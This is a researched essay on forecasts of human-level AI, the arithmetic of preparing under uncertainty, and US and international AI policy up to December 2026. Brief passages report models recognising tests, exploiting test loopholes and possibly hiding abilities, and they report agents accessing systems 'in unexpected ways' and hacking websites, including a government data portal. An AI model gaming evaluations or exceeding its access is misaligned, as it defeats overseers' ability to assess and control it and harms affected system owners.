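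The dispute over autonomous weapons shows what people can miss when they dismiss a fear as science fiction. Supporters of the weapons blamed public opposition on films, but when Young and Carpenter asked people for their reasons, only a few mentioned science fiction. The others gave philosophical, moral and tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. Supporters would have to answer those objections wherever they came from.

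### What the public expects and fears

The Swedish survey is one of the few that asked the public for dates. Fors Connolly and colleagues invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, and 1,026 replied between June and October 2024. The table groups their answers into broader periods.

| Development caused by AI | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
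| Major rise in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| AI that does all jobs as well as people | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

Only 13% of respondents expected human-level AI within 10 years, so films have presumably not convinced the public that it is close. Films might still have had some effect, since nobody knows what the figure would be in a country without them. The wording of the survey question also matters. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that it resembles the "all occupations" question in the AI Impacts surveys, which produces much later dates than the question about tasks.

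More respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence at some point than expected AI that could do every job. This is odd, because a machine far more intelligent than people should be able to do most of their work. Films may be part of the explanation, since they have made an uncontrollable machine much easier to picture than one that can do every job. But some respondents may have reasoned that a superintelligence could outwit people and still be unable to do physical jobs such as plumbing. The survey had no questions about films, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

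The Swedes also expected the film-like danger, uncontrollable superintelligence, to come later than AI that does every job. Within 10 years, about 28% of those who expected such a superintelligence thought it would arrive, compared with 46% for those who expected AI to do every job. People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect superintelligence slightly later, and older people tended to expect it sooner, but both relationships were weak.

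Unemployment and damage to democracy worried more people than superintelligence did, and most of those who expected these harms thought they would come within 10 years. Job losses were a common fear in Britain too, where the idea that machines would replace people was the best known of the eight ideas and one of the two that caused the most concern. People could get these fears from an employer's plans or a news report rather than from science fiction.

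Studies differ on how often people mention fiction when they talk about AI, probably because the questions differed. Of the 622 people who told Cave and colleagues how they would describe AI to a friend, only 14 mentioned fiction, though 156 mentioned robots. In Budapest, 50 of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked about it. A short description of AI gives little reason to mention a film, but a student who has to invent a terrible future on the spot will naturally use one that already exists, as did the one who answered, "Like the Matrix!"

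People are also unreliable judges of what has influenced them. Eight of the students said science fiction had not affected their views, but seven of those eight had referred to it during the interview. But mentioning a film doesn't prove that it shaped a belief, since referring to it may just be the quickest way to describe an idea to someone who has also seen it.

The clearest change in Budapest came from students' own use of AI. In 2021–22 many had never used anything more advanced than assistants like Siri, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about the future. By 2024–25 many had used ChatGPT or similar tools. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by machines. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students each time, and news coverage of AI had also grown, so personal use may not explain the whole change.

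Some students thought ChatGPT's fluency made the films look more plausible, while others thought using it showed how much the films exaggerated. Personal experience with AI is better evidence than a film, but it can still mislead people. Someone whose free chatbot gets a train time wrong may not believe that more advanced systems can prove difficult theorems. Someone impressed by a chatbot's well-written letter may not realise how often the same systems fail at longer work.

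## When an uncertain date justifies preparing

Preparing for human-level AI can be worthwhile even for someone who thinks it is probably decades away. The decision depends on the chance of an early arrival, how long the preparation takes, what it costs and how much harm it would prevent. A median date is little help in estimating any of these. By December 2026 governments had mostly chosen measures that would be useful whenever human-level AI arrives, such as audits and incident reporting. Measures that make sense mainly if it is near, such as limits on the pace of development, were still proposals.

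### The arithmetic

In this invented example, preparation costs 1 unit. If human-level AI arrives and nobody has prepared, the loss is 50. Preparation would avert a fifth of that loss, which is 10. Preparing therefore pays if the chance of arrival, multiplied by 10, comes to more than 1, so the chance has to exceed 10%. As a formula:

chance needed = C ÷ (s × L)

Here *C* is the cost of preparing, *L* is the loss without preparation, and *s* is the share of the loss that preparation averts. The relevant chance is that of human-level AI arriving while the preparation would still be useful, which might be any time in the next 10 or 15 years.

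A forecaster whose median date for AGI is 2050 can easily give it more than the 10% chance needed to justify preparing. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel named 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If preparation begun now stayed useful until 2039, its expected saving would be twice its cost.

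Two forecasters with the same median can also reach opposite decisions. One might give a 15% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2038 and spread the rest over the following century. The other might be almost certain that it arrives between 2045 and 2055, with only a 1% chance by 2038. Both have a median of 2050, but only the first has reason to prepare now. A government can justify preparing by the chance of early arrival, without claiming, as von der Leyen did, that human-level AI is coming next year.

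The answer changes a good deal with the other inputs.

| Change to the example | Chance of arrival needed |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Preparation costs 3 instead of 1 | 30% |
| Preparation averts a twentieth of the loss instead of a fifth | 40% |
| Preparation averts only a fiftieth of the loss | 100% |
| Preparation also prevents 0.8 units of harm from today's AI | 2% |

If preparation averts only a fiftieth of the loss, it saves no more than it costs, even if human-level AI is certain to arrive. Someone who is sure it will arrive in 2027 but thinks nothing would help has no reason to spend money on preparing, except perhaps to look for something that would help. In the last row, the benefits for today's AI cover most of the cost of preparation, so the forecast has to justify only 0.2 of that cost.

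Waiting may be better than preparing now if little can go wrong in the meantime. Suppose that preparation takes four years, costs 1 unit, and would prevent a loss of 10 units if it were finished before AI arrived. Starting now gives protection from the fifth year, and starting a year later gives it from the sixth, so the delay matters only if AI arrives in the fifth year. If the chance of that is 3%, waiting adds an expected loss of 0.3 units. But the extra year may also bring evidence that preparation is unnecessary, which would save the 1 unit. If the chance of such evidence is one in five, waiting saves 0.2 units on average, so it is better to start now. If the chance is one in two, waiting saves 0.5 units on average and is the better choice.

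Slow preparation is also less useful to people who expect human-level AI very soon, because it may finish too late. A forecast of 2027 is a good argument for measures that work within months rather than a programme that takes a decade to train safety inspectors.

### The case for acting early

In Barfield's *Startups and academics clash* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the company leaders may be too optimistic about when human-level AI will arrive. But he says that if there were a chance that aliens would arrive by 2030, or that another giant pandemic was coming, "we'd put some time into planning for it".

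The pandemic comparison is weak because health officials can use past pandemics to estimate how often they occur, and they know that vaccines and stocks of protective equipment help. Nobody has a similar record for human-level AI. The aliens are a closer match, since nobody would know in advance what they would do or how to respond. But Ó hÉigeartaigh asks only for "some time", and even a small chance that human-level AI will arrive is enough to justify that, though his comparison would not by itself justify a much larger commitment.

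Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people waiting for a clear sign that human-level AI is near will never see one that settles the matter. He cited a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky explained that people in a group try to look calm while they check whether anyone else is worried. A fire alarm gets them to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going. He expected plenty of signs that human-level AI was approaching, but no shared signal that would let people act without fear of looking foolish.

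Yudkowsky argues that people who can't see how to build something feel much the same whether it is two years away or 50, so the feeling is a poor guide to the date. His examples are inventors who misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose cases in which the expert was too pessimistic, but experts can also be too optimistic, as Herbert Simon was in his forecasts.

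One reader of the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is 20 rolls before every roll, including the one that succeeds. The comparison works if human-level AI depends on breakthroughs that come at random, but if it depends on steady improvement, like the growth in METR's time horizons, forecasters should get at least some warning.

Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that no robot would empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said that no system would score 80% to 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. Within months, systems had reached about 70% on that test, which was faster than expected but still below the range the researcher had named. Yudkowsky's point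 was that the panel had just agreed that AGI was decades away, although its members could say very little about the next two years.

The events of 2026 fit part of Yudkowsky's argument. METR's report on Anthropic persuaded some forecasters that superhuman AI researchers were a year away, while others who read it disagreed. But he also expected the fear of looking foolish to stop people from acting until very near the end, and it has not. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", and politicians are proposing laws without agreeing on a date. So either the end is near or people need less agreement to act than he thought.

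Governments face a version of the same problem, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls an "evidence dilemma". Early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI's abilities could leave society unprepared, or make it too late to reduce the harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted this account.

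In the second edition of the international report, written with advice from experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that acting early can entrench ineffective measures. That is worse than wasting money, because officials and companies get used to a bad rule and it becomes hard to replace.

One way to reduce the dilemma is to decide in advance how to respond if AI gains dangerous abilities. A company might promise to add specific safeguards once its models pass a test of hacking ability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most commitments are voluntary. They also report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests. A promise that depends on a test result gives little protection if the model can hide the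 ability.

### Tiny chances and large companies

If the possible loss is large enough, the arithmetic seems to justify almost anything. If the loss in the example were 50 million instead of 50, preparing would be worthwhile even if the chance of arrival were one in 10 million. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger extracts money by threatening an ever greater disaster. The problem is a good reason to distrust arguments that depend on tiny probabilities. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in 10 million from one in a billion, and an equally small chance that preparing itself causes a disaster would cancel the benefit.

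Most forecasters put the chance that human-level AI arrives in the next 15 years far above one in a million, so the objection does not apply to it. The objection could apply to the chance that this arrival would be catastrophic, but researchers' estimates of that are not tiny either. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance to outcomes such as human extinction. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) told the Washington State broadcaster TVW that the median view was about 10%. These figures are rough opinions on a question with no track record.

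MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) goes much further and says that human extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. To answer this, a critic has to dispute MIRI's account of how such a system would behave, because objections to reasoning from tiny probabilities don't apply to an outcome MIRI expects.

A government can first judge a measure by the more familiar losses it would prevent, such as a recession or a wave of cyberattacks, and leave out extinction. If those losses alone justify its cost, the government does not need to settle the argument about extinction. It needs much better evidence about that risk before spending heavily on a measure that is worth its cost only when extinction is included.

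Another common objection among sceptics, TVW reports, is that early rules may protect the largest companies from competition. For example, a legally required yearly audit costing $2 million would take 0.01% of revenue from a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20% from one with sales of $10 million. Yann LeCun told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will control so much of the information that people see. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, suspects that some executives call their technology dangerous so that everyone else will depend on them to manage it.

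Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and California's law on advanced AI puts its main duties on large developers. Such an exemption could fail if a cheaper method let a small company build a dangerous model. Self-regulation also favors the largest companies, since they then write the standards. Licensing raises the most serious concern about competition, because a regulator that must approve every advanced model can keep new competitors out. A duty to report accidents gives established companies much less of an advantage.

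### Whether distant fears crowd out present harms

Many critics object to the subject itself. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Kersting says he is far more concerned about existing harms, such as discrimination by AI systems. A British House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and should not distract policymakers, though it also said that catastrophe could not be ruled out and that early-warning indicators were lacking. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, adds that people in poorer countries may have more to fear from harms that are already possible, such as online misinformation in Kenya.

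Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

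Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within 10 years and how much it would matter. The warnings of catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms stayed the same or rose slightly. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

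In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale. The difference was just short of statistical significance after the researchers allowed for their many comparisons, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs. They did not test the effect of years of such coverage, since participants read the headlines once and answered straight away. They also did not test legislators, editors or research funders, who have to choose between priorities. A survey participant can rate both dangers as serious, but a parliamentary committee that spends its spring on superintelligence has less time for discrimination in hiring. In a summary for the University of Zurich, Hoes claimed only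 that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction achieves too little. In a preprint, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, say such talk has not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They found that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If they are right, a government that wants public support for long-term preparation may do best to start with present harms.

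### Measures for any date and measures for an early one

Some forms of preparation would be useful on almost any timeline, while others depend on human-level AI being close.

| Measure | If human-level AI arrives within two years | If it is decades away |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Outsiders learn what unreleased models can do | Testers find faults in products already on sale |
| Incident reporting | Officials hear quickly when companies lose control of a system | Engineers learn from a growing record of failures |
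| Better security | Thieves and AI agents find it harder to break in | Ordinary criminals do too |
| A pause in development | Researchers gain time for safety work | People wait longer for the benefits, and the safety work may not fit later systems |

Reporting also produces evidence that makes later decisions easier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points AI researchers from around the world agree on, calls on policymakers to set up ways for leading developers to share information about their systems. If companies had to publish figures like OpenAI's on how its agents perform on real research, outsiders could debate AI's progress with less guesswork.

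Computer security shows why it matters how long preparation takes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House said the companies' discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Both can be right, because banks, hospitals and governments need years to replace the encryption in their systems and so have to start well before anyone can break it.

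A pause is much harder to justify if human-level AI isn't expected soon. Suppose, in the units of the invented example, that a two-year pause would cause a loss of 5 and avert 25, half of the loss of 50. The pause is worthwhile if there is more than a 20% chance that human-level AI would otherwise arrive during it or soon after. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2039 may give only a 3% chance for the next two years.

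Most supporters of a pause expect human-level AI soon. The AI Futures Project, as quoted by thezvi, says that a pause or a substantial slowdown is "incredibly urgent" if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027. It would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, since a company that stops alone may fall behind. Phil Aroneanu, whose campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier AI development, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, time to write good laws. His reason depends less on the date, though Congress will have that time anyway if human-level AI is 20 years away.

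Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly, recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage and help society recover faster. They doubt that anyone can put useful probabilities on an AI catastrophe, so they favour policies that would help even if their view of AI is wrong. Their suggestions include protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents, and helping software developers use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do.

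They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because this would concentrate power and one company's failure could affect everyone. They would rather encourage competition, including from models that anyone can download. They concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so this part of their programme does not suit every forecast. Resilience also depends on society surviving the first failure and learning from it. That is a reasonable expectation for fraud, cyberattacks and unemployment, but not for the kind of disaster that MIRI expects, from which there is no recovery.

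### What governments had done by December 2026

Governments had adopted most of their measures in response to harms already seen, or as precautions against a catastrophe with no particular date. The proposals in Congress relied more on forecasts.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord with AI companies | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | Harms already seen |
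| US Super Intelligence Force | At work since October | Harms already seen |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Agreed in principle in September | Harms already seen |
| State laws on advanced AI | In force in California, later elsewhere | Possible catastrophe, with no date |
| Limits on the pace of AI development | Draft bill in Congress | Forecast of AI that improves itself |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bill in Congress | Forecast that people could not control it |

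Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", as several companies' agents had already done. The accord is voluntary, so the government is relying on the companies to comply. The Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, has also told companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

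The states have gone further by making some duties compulsory. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois all focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Tam's *United States* reports that California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026, that New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law that protects whistleblowers. Lawmakers passed these measures out of concern that AI could cause a catastrophe, but none of the duties depends on when human-level AI arrives.

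The case for the draft SAFE AI Act depends at least partly on how soon human-level AI might arrive. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI progress and with recursive self-improvement. It would let a federal agency limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require them to keep people in charge of AI research. Two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, rely on independent organisations to test models, and MONITOR would also require a licence before release.

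SAFE's timetable is too slow for the forecast behind its boldest provision. The government could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028, later than the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher to arrive. The delay would do little harm if human-level AI were coming in the 2040s.

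Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). If superintelligence is far away and the law defines it narrowly, a ban would do little harm, because nobody could break it yet. But a loose definition could make ordinary research a crime decades before the danger existed.

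None of these bills is likely to pass easily. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any law will have to survive a presidential veto, and sees this as a chance for lighter rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, and SAFE has one Republican sponsor.

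The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* links the plan to cases in which OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Even with today's AI, an American company's agents could get into Chinese infrastructure, and Washington would then need a quick way to convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. The investor Stephen Wu pointed out that the channel's usefulness will depend on how the two governments define an "incident" and on who answers at each end.
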